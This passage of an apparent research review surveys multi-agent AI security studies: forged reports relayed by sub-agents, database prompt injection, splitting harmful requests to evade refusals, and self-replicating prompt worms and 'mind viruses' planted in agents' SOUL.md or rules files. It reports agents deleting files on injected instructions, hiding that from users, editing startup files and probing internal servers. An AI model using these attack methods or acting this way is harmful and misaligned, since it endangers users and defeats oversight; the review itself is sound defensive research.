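Losing the warning sign probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. Opus 5 accepted the false claim in 21 cases where the report had kept the warning, compared with one case when it read the files itself. In the gloss condition, Haiku's reports dropped the warning more often, in 125 of 180 trials, but only 13% of those trials ended in harm, compared with 7% when the report kept the warning. That difference could easily be due to chance.

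Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation also removes the occasion to check claims. Opus 5 averaged 6.3 turns using tools when it read the stacked files itself and 3.2 when it delegated. The idea fits the finding that the attack didn't carry over to a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with a single search. But they haven't tested it by forcing or forbidding a check while keeping the delegation the same.

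How a false report reaches an agent can affect whether the agent accepts it. In one test, orchestrators received the same false report either as the result of a sub-agent's work or as a message from a peer. They accepted it in 102 of 120 trials (85%) as a sub-agent's result and in 18 of 39 (46%) as a peer's message. An agent may treat work it commissioned more like a tool's output than someone's opinion.

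Models that resist one kind of input can be more vulnerable to another. In simulated tests of 18 models, those that changed their answer most often because of a forged document tended to change it least often because another agent said so (rank correlation −0.76). Claude Sonnet 5 always gave in to the forged document and never to the bare assertion, while Llama 3.1 8B gave in 8% and 51% of the time, respectively. These results make it hard to accept Lupinacci and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from 2025 models, that models in general apply weaker standards to other agents. Some recent models reject another agent's unsupported claim but accept the same claim when it looks like evidence.

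A relay test with three simulated agents most clearly demonstrates the effect of a missing source. An attacking agent misled a worker, which then wrote its conclusion for an aggregator that saw neither the attacker's messages nor the original source. Five models served as the aggregator, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. With an honest worker, the aggregators made no errors in 780 trials. When the attacker fooled the worker, they repeated its error in 751 of 757 trials.

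An aggregator that sees only the worker's report has little basis for any other answer, so that 99% doesn't necessarily mean the aggregators were gullible. When Wang and Mannby also gave them the source, the aggregators made no errors in 780 trials, even though the attacker fooled the workers as often as before.

Besides access to the source, a simple warning may also help. In a small test with a real coding product, the system failed on 15 of 40 facts without a safeguard. The system failed on 3 when a verifier required the sub-agent to quote the original record, and on 1 when the verifier was only told that the files might be unreliable. The difference between 3 and 1 is too small to show which safeguard works better.

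Going back to the source is also riskier when the source contains an instruction. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked for advice from a web page that contained a planted instruction to delete a file. One sub-agent read the page and deleted the file. A second sub-agent, assigned to verify the first one's work, opened the page itself, confirmed that the headings and topics were right, and carried out the same deletion. The orchestrator accepted both reports, and its answer to the user didn't mention the missing file. This is a single case with one family of models, but it shows why going back to the source, a remedy for forged facts, might not work for injected instructions.

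### Adding agents to a database assistant

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested the same attack on a system as it grew. The attacker plants text in a company's public staff table to get social security numbers from a private table, which some users can read but the attacker can't. When one of those users asks an innocent question, such as which department someone works in, the database agent reads the planted text and may fetch the private numbers.

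They tested the database agent alone, then with an orchestrator between it and the user, then with an added agent that sends emails, and finally with two more agents for writing reports and scheduling meetings. In the first two setups, the attacker's goal was to copy the numbers into the public table, while in the last two, which included the email agent, it was to have them emailed to an outside address. Because the goals differ, the first two setups can fairly be compared only with each other, as can the last two.

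The table gives the average number of user queries per successful attack, so a lower number means a more vulnerable system. The three numbers in each cell are for a small, a medium and a large database, with about 500 runs for each. In these tests the attacker didn't know how the database was organised.

| Model | Database agent alone | With orchestrator | With email agent | With two more agents |
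|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12, 25, 42 | 8, 10, 13 | 7, 7, 13 | 6, 6, 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 167, 250, 167 | 42, 46, 63 | 42, 34, 56 | 56, 28, 42 |
| o4-mini | 250, 250, none | 225, 500, 450 | none | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | none | 78, 450, 500 | none | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23, 30, 39 | 24, 41, 62 | 18, 20, 14 | 46, 42, 33 |

For GPT-4.1, adding an orchestrator raised the number of successful attacks from about 8 to about 31 in 1,500 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 went from none to about eight. By the $3/n$ rule, its standalone result put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.2%, but the rate with an orchestrator was about 0.5%. For both models, the standalone failure rate was a lower bound on the rate with an orchestrator but a poor estimate of it.

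Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash instead succeeded slightly less often when it gained an orchestrator, falling from about 51 successes to about 41, which is within the range of chance. The later comparison is more convincing. Adding the report and scheduling agents cut successful attacks on Gemini from about 89 to about 38, although neither agent took part in the attack. Naik and colleagues don't explain why. The longer list of available agents may have changed how the orchestrator planned its work, or made it less likely to pass the request on.

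Naik and colleagues conclude that safety in a single-agent setting doesn't indicate safety in a multi-agent one, or the reverse. That seems right as a practical warning, but part of the inconsistency comes from the change in the attack's goal. When the attacker knew the database's layout, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 alone succeeded about once in every 10 to 15 queries, while attacks on the systems with an email agent never succeeded. The logs suggest that this difference came from the attack's content rather than the extra agents. The same database agent called the planted text malicious when it contained an instruction to email an outside address, but treated it as a technical obstacle and tried to work around it when the instruction was to change the database. Naik and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained the model to recognise phishing.

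In the system with an email agent, they also combined the most robust model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the most vulnerable, GPT-4.1 mini. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini in the other roles, an attack succeeded once in every 6 to 16 queries. With the roles reversed, no attack succeeded in four of the six tests, and in the other two a successful attack took an average of 84 and 250 queries. As in Claude Code, the agent that read the hostile text mattered more than the orchestrator. When GPT-4.1 mini read the attacker's instruction, it passed on a paraphrase that hid the instruction's purpose, so Claude Sonnet 4 never saw the original text, which it had recognised as malicious when reading it directly.

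## Does dividing a task among agents make harmful requests easier to complete?

Most of the attacks so far came from outsiders. In misuse, the harmful request comes from the user, and dividing the work among several agents could make it easier or harder to complete.

It could be easier because each agent sees only part of the task. Suppose a user asks a system to send fake invoices to a company's customers. One agent types an amount into a field and another presses "send", and both do the same for honest users all day. It could be harder because every extra agent is another chance for a refusal. If any refusal stops the task, and agent $i$ refuses with probability $r_i$ independently of the others, the request gets through with probability

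$$\prod_i (1-r_i).$$

A single agent that refuses 75% of harmful requests lets 25% through. If four agents shared each task and each still refused 75% of the time, only 0.4% would get through. But if each agent recognised the harm in only 10% of the fragments it received, 66% would get through. The four agents would let through the same 25% as the single agent if each refused about 29% of the time.

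If each agent responds as it did when tested alone, the system will complete harmful requests no more often than a single agent does, as with a payment that three agents must approve. But an agent that sees only a fragment of a request may respond differently, so this upper bound may not hold when a task is divided.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested the effect of splitting alone by giving agents harmful tasks either whole or as harmless-looking subtasks. When the tasks were whole, refusals accounted for 88% to 96% of the failures in six of the agents tested. When the tasks were split, refusals almost disappeared, and most failures occurred because agents couldn't operate the services involved. An attacker who can split a task this way doesn't need an orchestrator, so a benchmark that presents every request whole may understate the risk from a standalone agent too.

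### Thirteen arrangements of the same model

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, ran the most thorough matched comparison of misuse. They rebuilt three single-agent benchmarks for groups of agents:

- BrowserART has 100 harmful tasks in a web browser, such as phishing and fraud.
- RedCode-Gen has 160 requests to write malware, each consisting of a function's name and a description of what it should do.
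- OS-Harm has 44 harmful tasks on a desktop computer, which the agent operates through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

The requests, environments and scoring rules stayed the same, and only the arrangement of the agents changed. None of the agents' prompts mentioned safety, so any refusal came from the model's own training.

One of the 13 configurations was the standalone agent. In three others, an orchestrator gave a single executor a general goal, a detailed plan (the "batch" executor) or one step at a time. In three more, the orchestrator divided the work among two, three or four specialists with different tools. In the browser, for example, four specialists handled clicking, typing, scrolling and navigation. The remaining six connected four specialists in a chain or a mesh, or let the agents in a star or a mesh see more of what had already happened.

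Each run ended in one of four outcomes: a refusal during planning, a refusal after the work had been handed out, some harmful action without completing the task, or a completed harmful task. In one browser task, the user asked for an email that appeared to come from a vendor and mentioned an invented meeting, to get confidential project details from a manager. GPT-4o refused when it worked alone. In the star with four specialists, no agent refused, and the orchestrator had one specialist fill in the address, subject and text and another click "send".

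The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed in each configuration:

| Configuration | BrowserART | RedCode-Gen | OS-Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| One executor, general goal | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| One executor, detailed plan (batch) | 5.0 | 23.1 | 4.5 |
| One executor, step by step | 3.0 | 25.0 | 2.3 |
| Star, two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
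| Star, three specialists | 27.0 | 23.8 | 6.8 |
| Star, four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Same star, agents see their own reasoning | 32.0 | 21.2 | 13.6 |
| Same star, shared memory | 33.0 | 23.8 | 9.1 |
| Chain, four specialists | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh, four specialists | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |
| Same mesh, agents see their own reasoning | 11.0 | 19.4 | 15.9 |
| Same mesh, shared memory | 8.0 | 15.0 | 18.2 |

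Most configurations did worse than the standalone agent: seven of the 12 on browser tasks, all 12 on coding tasks and eight on desktop tasks.

### Counterexamples in the browser

The standalone agent completed 10% of the harmful tasks. With the same model, requests and goal, the systems with one executor each completed 5% and the mesh completed 7%, so these results are counterexamples to the strict claim.

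Each of these differences is small, and a difference between five and ten tasks out of 100 could easily be due to chance. A language model scored the outcomes, which also adds some noise. Hagag and colleagues reviewed the cases that a second automated check had flagged, then spot-checked a tenth of the remaining logs and disagreed with the score in 7% of that sample. They corrected the errors they found, but the scores for the unchecked logs may be wrong at a similar rate.

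The evidence is much stronger if we count any harmful action as a success for the attacker, even when the agents didn't finish the task. The standalone agent took a harmful action on 24% of the browser tasks, compared with 6% for the executor with a general goal and 7% for the batch executor. Gaps that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. A loss of ability doesn't explain the batch executor's lower rate either, because it completed 39 of 42 ordinary browser tasks, the same number as the standalone agent. The mesh is a weaker counterexample, because it took a harmful action on 18% of the tasks and completed only 34 of the 42 ordinary ones.

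Harmful requests were completed more often with several specialists, though less often with one executor. Hagag and colleagues attribute the increase to the harmful intent being split among the specialists. In the star, each call to a specialist starts with only the orchestrator's instruction in its context, so the specialist never sees the original request unless the orchestrator passes it on. The results with four specialists are consistent with this explanation, as 55 of the 100 requests got past the planning stage and the specialists stopped only two of them.

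The orchestrator also became less likely to refuse when it directed specialists. GPT-4o refused 75% of the browser tasks during planning when it worked alone, 90% to 94% when it gave a single executor a goal or a plan, and only 40% to 45% when it directed specialists. Splitting up the request can't explain that drop, because the orchestrator still saw all of it. Choosing one action at a time might keep an orchestrator from considering the purpose of the task, but that doesn't seem to explain the drop either, since the orchestrator that directed a single executor step by step refused 82% of the requests. The cause may be the wording of the orchestrator's prompt or the list of specialists, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

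The mesh fits the explanation better. Each of its agents could see the goal, and the system refused 78% of the requests during planning, about as many as the standalone agent did.

### Code and desktops

On RedCode-Gen, the ranking of the three layouts changed. The chain was the riskiest, completing 42.5% of the harmful tasks. The mesh completed 20.6% and the star 17.5%, too close to say clearly that the star was safer. The chain's agents worked in a fixed order of design, code, review and test. They refused only 8% of requests during planning, compared with 84% for the standalone agent. Hagag and colleagues suggest that because this order resembles ordinary software development, a request for malware looks like a normal specification by the time it reaches the later agents. They didn't test this explanation, for example by changing the order or the job titles.

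The coding results also show the second effect, the extra chances to refuse. When an orchestrator directed two, three or four specialists, 74% to 86% of the malware requests got past planning, and the agents then refused 42% to 45% of those. In the browser, agents refused only 3% to 9% of the requests that got past planning. Agents probably refused more often when coding because a fragment of code, such as a function named after a type of network attack, often reveals its purpose in a way that an instruction to click button 36 does not. These later refusals stopped a lot of harm, but not enough to make up for the refusals lost during planning.

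The desktop results are harder to interpret. There were 44 tasks, so the standalone agent's 4.5% is two tasks and the highest figure, 18.2%, is eight. GPT-4o was also very poor at using a desktop. Working alone, it completed one of 50 ordinary tasks, and it completed none in any of the groups. A low rate of completed harm might therefore reflect a lack of skill more than good judgement.

Shared memory could help agents see what a task is for, or give them more of the information they need to carry it out. With GPT-4o, moving from private to shared memory raised completed harm in four of the six combinations of layout and benchmark, lowered it in one and left it unchanged in one. The largest changes were on RedCode-Gen, where completed harm rose from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star layout and fell from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh layout. Neither change is clearly larger than chance would produce,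 so the data don't show that shared memory makes a system safer or more dangerous.

### Other models

Hagag and colleagues ran the browser tasks on five more models. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks completed, with four specialists in the last three columns:

| Model | Alone | Batch executor | Two specialists | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 5 | 38 | 31 | 16 | 7 |
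| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 9 | 23 | 40 | 37 | 21 | 20 |
| Llama 70B | 27 | 34 | 42 | 35 | 26 | 36 |

GPT-5.4 stayed at or below 3% in every browser configuration. On RedCode-Gen, it completed no harmful tasks alone or in any system with an orchestrator. The chain completed two of 160, and the mesh completed one when its agents could see their own earlier reasoning. The arrangement of agents seems to matter most for models that are already fairly willing to help with harmful requests. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL scored almost the same alone, but the batch executor halved GPT-4o's score and more than doubled Qwen3-VL's.

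Although GPT-5.4's completion rates were low, the batch executor made it much more likely to start on something harmful. It took some harmful action on 3% of the tasks when it worked alone in the browser and on 28% with the batch executor, although it completed only 3% of the tasks with the executor. Refusals during planning fell from 93% to 61%. The same design had made GPT-4o much safer, so a developer who tested it on GPT-4o and then upgraded the model would have misjudged its effect.

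Across all the models and benchmarks tested, there are 132 comparisons between a multi-agent system and the standalone agent running on the same model. The multi-agent system completed more harmful tasks in 82, fewer in 21 and the same number in 29. Many of the differences are only one or two tasks, and each group of 12 comparisons shares one standalone result, so a chance error in that result would affect all 12. Still, it's fair to conclude that dividing the work usually, but not always, increased misuse in these tests.

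*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping group of researchers, supports both points. The researchers reran BrowserART with newer models. Qwen3-235B completed 17% of the harmful tasks alone, 36% in a star, 34% in a star with shared memory and 22% in a mesh. The increase from 17% to 36% is very unlikely to be noise (95% confidence interval 7 to 31 points), but the mesh's 22% can't be distinguished from the standalone result. GPT-5.4 ranged from 0% to 4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0% to 5%.

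GPT-5.4's standalone score was 0% in the first paper and 3% in the second, which used a different model as the judge. This 3-point difference is as large as the one between GPT-5.4 alone and GPT-5.4 in a star configuration in the first paper, so differences of this size between configurations probably don't mean much.

Both sets of results concern malicious users and may not apply to prompt injection. In a mesh, every agent can see a harmful request and refuse it, but every agent may also see text injected by an outsider, and each one might follow it.

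### Where refusals get lost

Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, also included a standalone agent. They compared it with five multi-agent designs from existing frameworks, all running GPT-4o. Three were stars, and in the other two the agents passed work directly to each other. The benchmarks covered running harmful code (RedCode), malicious instructions added to an ordinary request (ASB), harmful tasks on websites (SafeArena) and harmful use of tools (AgentHarm). The table gives the percentage of attacks that the agents carried out completely:

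| Benchmark | Standalone | Magentic-One (star) | LangGraph (star) | OpenAI Agents (star) | Swarm (peers) | LangGraph (peers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedCode | 62.5 | 83.7 | 52.8 | 69.8 | 73.0 | 24.5 |
| ASB | 81.5 | 92.5 | 75.6 | 70.7 | 99.0 | 84.0 |
| SafeArena | 46.0 | 33.6 | 16.8 | not reported | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| AgentHarm | 57.3 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 20.5 | 65.9 | 27.6 |

In 12 of the 19 comparisons, the multi-agent system completed fewer attacks than the standalone agent. Some of the gaps, such as the fall from 57.3% to 19.0% on AgentHarm, are far too large to be due to chance. These are further counterexamples to the strict claim, larger than those in the BrowserART results.

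This comparison is less closely matched, though, because the standalone agent used ReAct prompting while each framework had its own prompts and planning method. The differences therefore can't be attributed to the number of agents alone. At least one row also contains an error, since the four outcomes for OpenAI Agents on AgentHarm add up to 113%. If the reported refusal rate is correct, at most 12% of attacks could have been completed, which is still well below the standalone agent's rate.

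A system can complete fewer harmful requests without refusing more of them. On RedCode, the LangGraph star completed fewer attacks than the standalone agent (52.8% against 62.5%), but it also refused fewer (12% against 28%). It more often attempted the task and failed, and a more capable model might have succeeded. On AgentHarm, the same star refused 80% of the requests and the standalone agent refused 40%, so the star's lower completion rate there does reflect more refusals.

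Arora and colleagues also traced which agent refused and what happened afterwards. On AgentHarm, the planner stopped 79% of the tasks in LangGraph but only 3% in Magentic-One. Magentic-One's planner sometimes declined to write a plan, but the framework had no instruction to stop when that happened, so it called the sub-agents anyway. The sub-agents then stopped 52% of the tasks. They acted as a second line of defence, which the system needed only because it continued after the planner refused.

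The opposite happened on SafeArena, where Magentic-One's orchestrator gave its web agent tiny instructions, such as opening a site or clicking a button. In 66% of the runs, no agent objected. In LangGraph, where sub-agents received larger pieces of the task and could take several steps before reporting back, the figure was 30%. Arora and colleagues conclude that tiny instructions hide the harmful purpose from the sub-agents, which agrees with the browser results from Hagag and colleagues. However, Magentic-One and LangGraph also differ in how they plan. Magentic-One writes its plan before carrying it out, and its orchestrator may not reconsider whether the goal is harmful.

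The formula for independent refusals assumed that one refusal stops the task, but an orchestrator can give refused work to a different sub-agent. Arora and colleagues found this kind of reassignment in at most 5% of runs on any benchmark. On ASB, however, the system in OpenAI Agents carried on after the planner refused or gave a warning in 44% of runs. A developer could fix this with ordinary code that ends the task after a refusal, but the code would also stop some legitimate tasks that an agent had refused by mistake.

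Which agent stops harmful tasks also depends on the model. With a small Qwen3 model, Magentic-One's planner stopped none of the AgentHarm tasks, but its sub-agents stopped 82%. On RedCode, no agent refused or gave a warning in 99% of Magentic-One's runs.

### Planners and orchestrators under attack

Two other benchmarks compare roles and layouts but don't include a standalone agent, so they can't test the strict claim. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a system in which a planner breaks down the user's task and an executor calls the tools. The user tasks come from AgentDojo, with some revisions.

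When a user directly asked for a harmful action, the systems complied 81% to 93% of the time, depending on the models. High compliance is less alarming here because the harmful actions included setting up recurring payments and deleting calendar events, which a user might legitimately want.

Dong and colleagues also inserted instructions to do something harmful at different points in the system. With GPT models, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when they added the instruction to the planner's input, 61% in the planner's message to the executor, and 76% in the executor's report back. With Gemini models, the rates were 89%, 85% and 78%. They conclude that the planner is the more dangerous target because its mistakes affect every later step.

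The evidence for this is mixed. In the GPT system, the planner and executor ran on different models, so the difference between roles may partly be a difference between models. In the Gemini system, where both roles used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Dong and colleagues put harmful instructions into one agent's system prompt and succeeded 85.2% of the time with either the planner or the executor. However, attacks aimed at leaking private data succeeded more often on the planner (77% against 63%).

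These attacks also require access to the system's internal messages or prompts, which an outsider usually doesn't have. In the tests with forged files in Claude Code and planted text in a company database, the weakness of the agent that read the text mattered more than the strength of the orchestrator. The two findings are compatible because a compromised planner may do more damage, while the agent that reads outside material is easier to reach.

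*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested 300 attacks on systems of four agents, using ten models that are now old. Each system worked in one of five fields, such as finance or healthcare. The attacks included direct and indirect prompt injection, requests falsely attributed to someone in authority, and agents that the researchers had corrupted.

The effect of the layout depended on the type of attack. Averaged over the ten models, indirect injection succeeded 27% of the time with an orchestrator, 56% when the agents took turns in a fixed order, and 52% when each agent chose who went next. Direct injection, where the malicious instruction was part of the user's request, succeeded 82%, 79% and 68% of the time in the same three layouts, so the orchestrator offered no advantage there. Requests that claimed false authority succeeded about 80% of the time in all three.

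So an orchestrator may help against text from outside, even if it doesn't help against the user. More of the indirect injections failed to reach their goal with an orchestrator than with fixed turns. This doesn't seem to be because the agents refused more often, since refusals averaged under 4% in both setups.

Kavathekar and colleagues also report that systems built with CrewAI were safer than those built with AutoGen, but for designs with an orchestrator, this difference depends on one model, Llama 3.1 8B. CrewAI's average safety score for these designs was 37 out of 100, including a score of 77 with Llama 3.1 8B. Without that model, CrewAI averaged 30.5, while AutoGen averaged 30.9 with the same six models.

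## How far have attacks spread from agent to agent?

Since 2024, researchers have written text that spreads from agent to agent much like a computer worm spreads between machines, without further help from the person who released it. An agent that reads the text carries out the attacker's task and also puts the text somewhere another agent will read it. In simulations, such text has passed from one agent to the next ten times in a row. But one attack that infected whole groups of agents died out when researchers removed a single feature from it.

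### Three attacks from 2024

Researchers at Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and Intuit built a worm called Morris II and, according to Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*, tested it on ChatGPT, Gemini and the open-source model LLaVA. It targeted simulated email assistants that look up stored messages when they write new ones. If an assistant looked up a poisoned email, it could include that email in its next message and so pass it to another user's assistant. *AgentWorm* describes this as spread over a single hop, which stops once the assistant no longer retrieves the poisoned email.

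Agent Smith spread through an image instead of text. Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million LLaVA-1.5 agents that chatted in random pairs and kept the images they received. One specially altered image in one agent's memory infected almost all of them. In both attacks, the memory system did much of the copying by storing whatever came in word for word or pixel for pixel, so the attacker didn't have to get the agent to pass anything on.

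*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested text-only attacks on agents running GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the first experiment, one agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and later agents planned, summarised, edited and wrote. The text planted in that document gave each agent a task suited to its tools and told it to repeat the whole text in its output. Lee and Tiwari compared this with an injection that told the first agent to pass an instruction to the second, but did not tell the second to pass it on.

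When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, the ordinary injection rarely compromised more than two agents. The self-replicating injection could spread further, though it succeeded about 20% less often than when all the agents shared one message history. With a shared history and more than three agents, the ordinary injection was slightly better at stealing data than the self-replicating one, probably because self-replication also required each agent to copy the attack correctly.

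The second experiment put 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents, one of them already infected, in a simulated town where they talked in random pairs. The attack reached all 10 agents in the smallest town by turn 4.7 and all 50 in the largest by about turn 10.7. Lee and Tiwari conclude that it spread more efficiently in larger towns, because the time it needed grew more slowly than the population. But that is true of any attack that grows exponentially. If each agent has one partner per turn, the number infected can at most double each turn, so an attack needs at least four turns to reach 10 agents and at least six to reach 50. This attack came close to the minimum in the smallest town and took nearly twice the minimum in the largest.

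This fast spread depended on manipulating the importance score that the model assigned to each memory. The agents recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by that score. Without the manipulation, the number of infected agents quickly fell to zero, even though the agents ran on the same model and met in the same way. They presumably stopped recalling the attack. Persistence, one of the five factors in Matsuoka's formula, therefore determined whether the attack reached every agent or died out.

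### A mind virus in a team of programmers

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and a different way for attacks to spread. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads agents that adopt it to pass it on. A mind virus spreads by persuasion through ordinary messages and doesn't need a memory system that copies text automatically.

In their first experiment, six agents worked on a shared software project for 30 turns each. They took tasks from a queue, ran commands, read and wrote shared files, and could send each other private messages. The researchers infected one agent by writing the virus into its system prompt and left it with only the messaging tool. In the fully connected layout, this agent could message all five others. In the two-hop layout, it could message only one, which could reach the other four.

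The researchers developed the viruses by a simple form of evolution. A language model, Kimi K2.5, wrote candidate prompts, the researchers measured how well each spread, and Kimi then produced variations over several generations. They used Kimi because Claude models refused to do it. Two of the viruses were mostly harmless, one promoting the welfare of whales and the other the welfare of AI systems. Of the two harmful ones, one promoted the global dominance of a single country (China, America or Germany) and the other the dominance of AI over humans.

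It is harder to tell whether an agent has adopted an idea than whether it has sent a payment. At the end of each run, the researchers warned the agents that they were about to lose their context and gave them one more turn to write in their memory files. A language model then scored each file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, for a file that clearly advocated the ideology, counted as an infection. This strict standard can miss infections in agents that keep poor notes. DeepSeek V3.2 counted as uninfected by the AI welfare virus because it didn't write to its memory, which the researchers attributed mainly to a lack of skill.

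The harmless viruses spread on nearly all the models. The AI dominance virus spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

The infections also changed what the agents did. A team of Haiku agents with the whale virus started writing code to translate whale calls. In one run with the AI dominance virus, Gemini agents dropped their programming tasks, wrote a manifesto, edited a startup file so that the message would persist, and sent requests to the cloud server's internal address. Only one run in 20 included such requests. Changes to startup files were much more common, as were messages about isolating or "purging" agents that hadn't joined. Some of these messages passed between agents that had both started out uninfected.

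The viruses spread weakly past the first hop. Few agents became infected in the two-hop layout, because the agent in the middle usually failed to infect the others, though it succeeded in some trials. In the fully connected layout, the first agent did much of the infecting. A high infection rate there mostly shows that one agent with a specially written system prompt can persuade five others, not that those five would persuade anyone else. The researchers had also evolved the viruses in this layout, where a virus could score well without spreading past the first hop.

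The planted email in the three-agent payment system needs two handovers, so results from a fully connected team would probably exaggerate its chances.

### Ten hops without a shared context

Papadopoulos and colleagues then tested longer chains. In each meeting, two agents exchanged messages for a limited number of turns and then lost their context, so the virus could survive only in files. Each agent had a memory file and a file called SOUL.md, whose contents went into its system prompt every time it started up. The setup imitated OpenClaw, the self-hosted system behind the voting figures discussed earlier. They normally counted an agent as infected if its files contained both the virus's content and instructions likely to make the agent spread it next time.

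If each infected agent infected several more, there would soon be too many meetings to simulate, so the researchers ran a fixed number at each hop and divided them evenly among the agents infected at the previous hop. The share of meetings that end in an infection is an estimate of $p$, the probability that one meeting passes the virus on. The virus tends to grow if each infected agent meets more than $1/p$ others, which is equivalent to exceeding the epidemic threshold of $R = 1$.

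Some ideological viruses lasted all ten hops with their message mostly intact. Those from the programming team often didn't last that long intact, so the researchers had to evolve new viruses on two-hop chains. Many that did well over two hops kept spreading over ten but lost their message. One began as a claim that agents owed their existence to American technology, and by a late hop had become a "protocol" about their dependence on Linux and a type of processor.

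In the ten-hop runs, the researchers counted an agent as infected if its files held anything likely to be passed on, even if the original ideology was gone. This definition makes sense for studying how ideas change, but a high infection rate under it doesn't mean that an attacker's goal would have survived.

The most successful viruses avoided this drift by including an instruction for each agent to copy part of the text word for word. The researchers compare these viruses to quines, computer programs that print their own source code.

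Four other viruses instructed agents to take a specific action: advertise a cryptocurrency in a text file, secretly change the version-control software so that it marked every file the user saved through it, delete the user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Haiku had rejected every harmful ideology, but it accepted an instruction to delete files when another agent presented this as routine tidying of a shared computer. An attempt to evolve a virus that steals secrets failed completely on Haiku and had some success on Gemini.

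The infection rate for these action viruses dropped a little at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. The table shows what happened when infected agents met clean ones:

| Agent carrying the virus | Share of later carriers | Virus passed on | Carrier failed to spread it | Target didn't adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, virus in SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
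| Later agent, virus only in other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Averaged over both kinds of later agent, $p$ is about $0.88 \times 0.55 + 0.12 \times 0.17 \approx 0.50$. A carrier would therefore need to meet more than two clean agents for the virus to grow. That isn't many, but the meetings favored the virus, because the two agents had at least ten turns to talk and mostly had nothing else to do.

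The table also shows that the spread broke down at the carriers, which often started up with the virus in SOUL.md but didn't bring it up. When a later carrier did bring it up, the target adopted it 71% of the time (55 out of 77), compared with 62% (61 out of 99) for the first agent, so later targets were no more resistant. In runs with programming tasks, carriers tended to work on leftover project files without mentioning the virus. In the simulations of shared documents, infected assistants similarly left the attack out of many of the documents they wrote.

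### Models and circumstances

The models' order of susceptibility was different for the action viruses than for the AI dominance virus. GPT-5.4 had been immune to the AI dominance virus but was about as susceptible as Haiku to the action viruses, so testing it with only one payload would have been misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to both. When the researchers put an action virus in Sonnet's own SOUL.md, it removed the text and warned the other agent. The researchers also evolved viruses specifically against Sonnet, but even those with harmless actions failed to spread, because Sonnet treated self-replication itself as a problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, though less so when its SOUL.md was blank.

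Agents with blank SOUL.md files were more likely to catch the virus, and agents with tasks were less likely to. Telling agents they were talking on a social network made them more suspicious, and a short warning about mind viruses stopped the spread almost entirely.

The viruses shared an odd style, with talk of resonance, nodes and consciousness that outlasts a loss of memory. The style seems to come mostly from Kimi, the model that wrote them. Themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% of Kimi's first drafts and 99% of the successful viruses, so selection had little to do with it. The style still seemed to help a bit, because the harmful viruses spread less well on average when the researchers removed it.

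To test whether the attacks would work on a real network, the researchers built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the viruses had to spread through public posts. The same evolutionary method produced nothing that spread. A post sometimes infected the first agent, but that agent's reposts were too diluted to infect other agents. One hybrid attack on Gemini 3 Flash had moderate success. It persuaded the agent to run a script that overwrote SOUL.md, as ordinary malware would.

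Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. A virus for a particular purpose is expensive to develop and may not work on another model. Harmful ones also have to overcome the training that protects models from jailbreaks. Attackers often don't need one. The agents in a typical programming team share a computer, so compromising one agent already gives access to that computer, and on a site like Moltbook, an attacker can simply flood the network with posts. The researchers expect mind viruses to become more useful as companies give important permissions to agents that, like the payment agent, outsiders can reach only through several others.

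This seems like a fair reading of their evidence, but the limit may partly reflect their evolutionary search, which they describe as basic and didn't optimise. GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained with far more computing power, was much more successful than human attackers at prompt injection. Nobody seems to have published a test of mind viruses with an attacker that strong.

### A worm for OpenClaw

*AgentWorm* used unmodified OpenClaw software on an isolated network. OpenClaw loads a file of operating rules into the agent's system prompt at the start of every session. The worm gets the agent to write the attack into this file in two places. One copy makes the agent run the attacker's commands whenever it starts up, and the other makes it send the attack to other agents when it talks in a shared channel.

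An infected agent could try to infect the next one by sharing a link, recommending a malicious add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or pasting the full text into the chat. Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of the attacks succeeded. Add-ons worked best, at 82%. The longest chains reached five hops. Chains broke down mainly because models reworded the text as they passed it on. Links and add-ons largely avoid that problem, since every agent downloads the same file. Adapted versions of the attack infected another framework, Hermes Agent, at similar rates.

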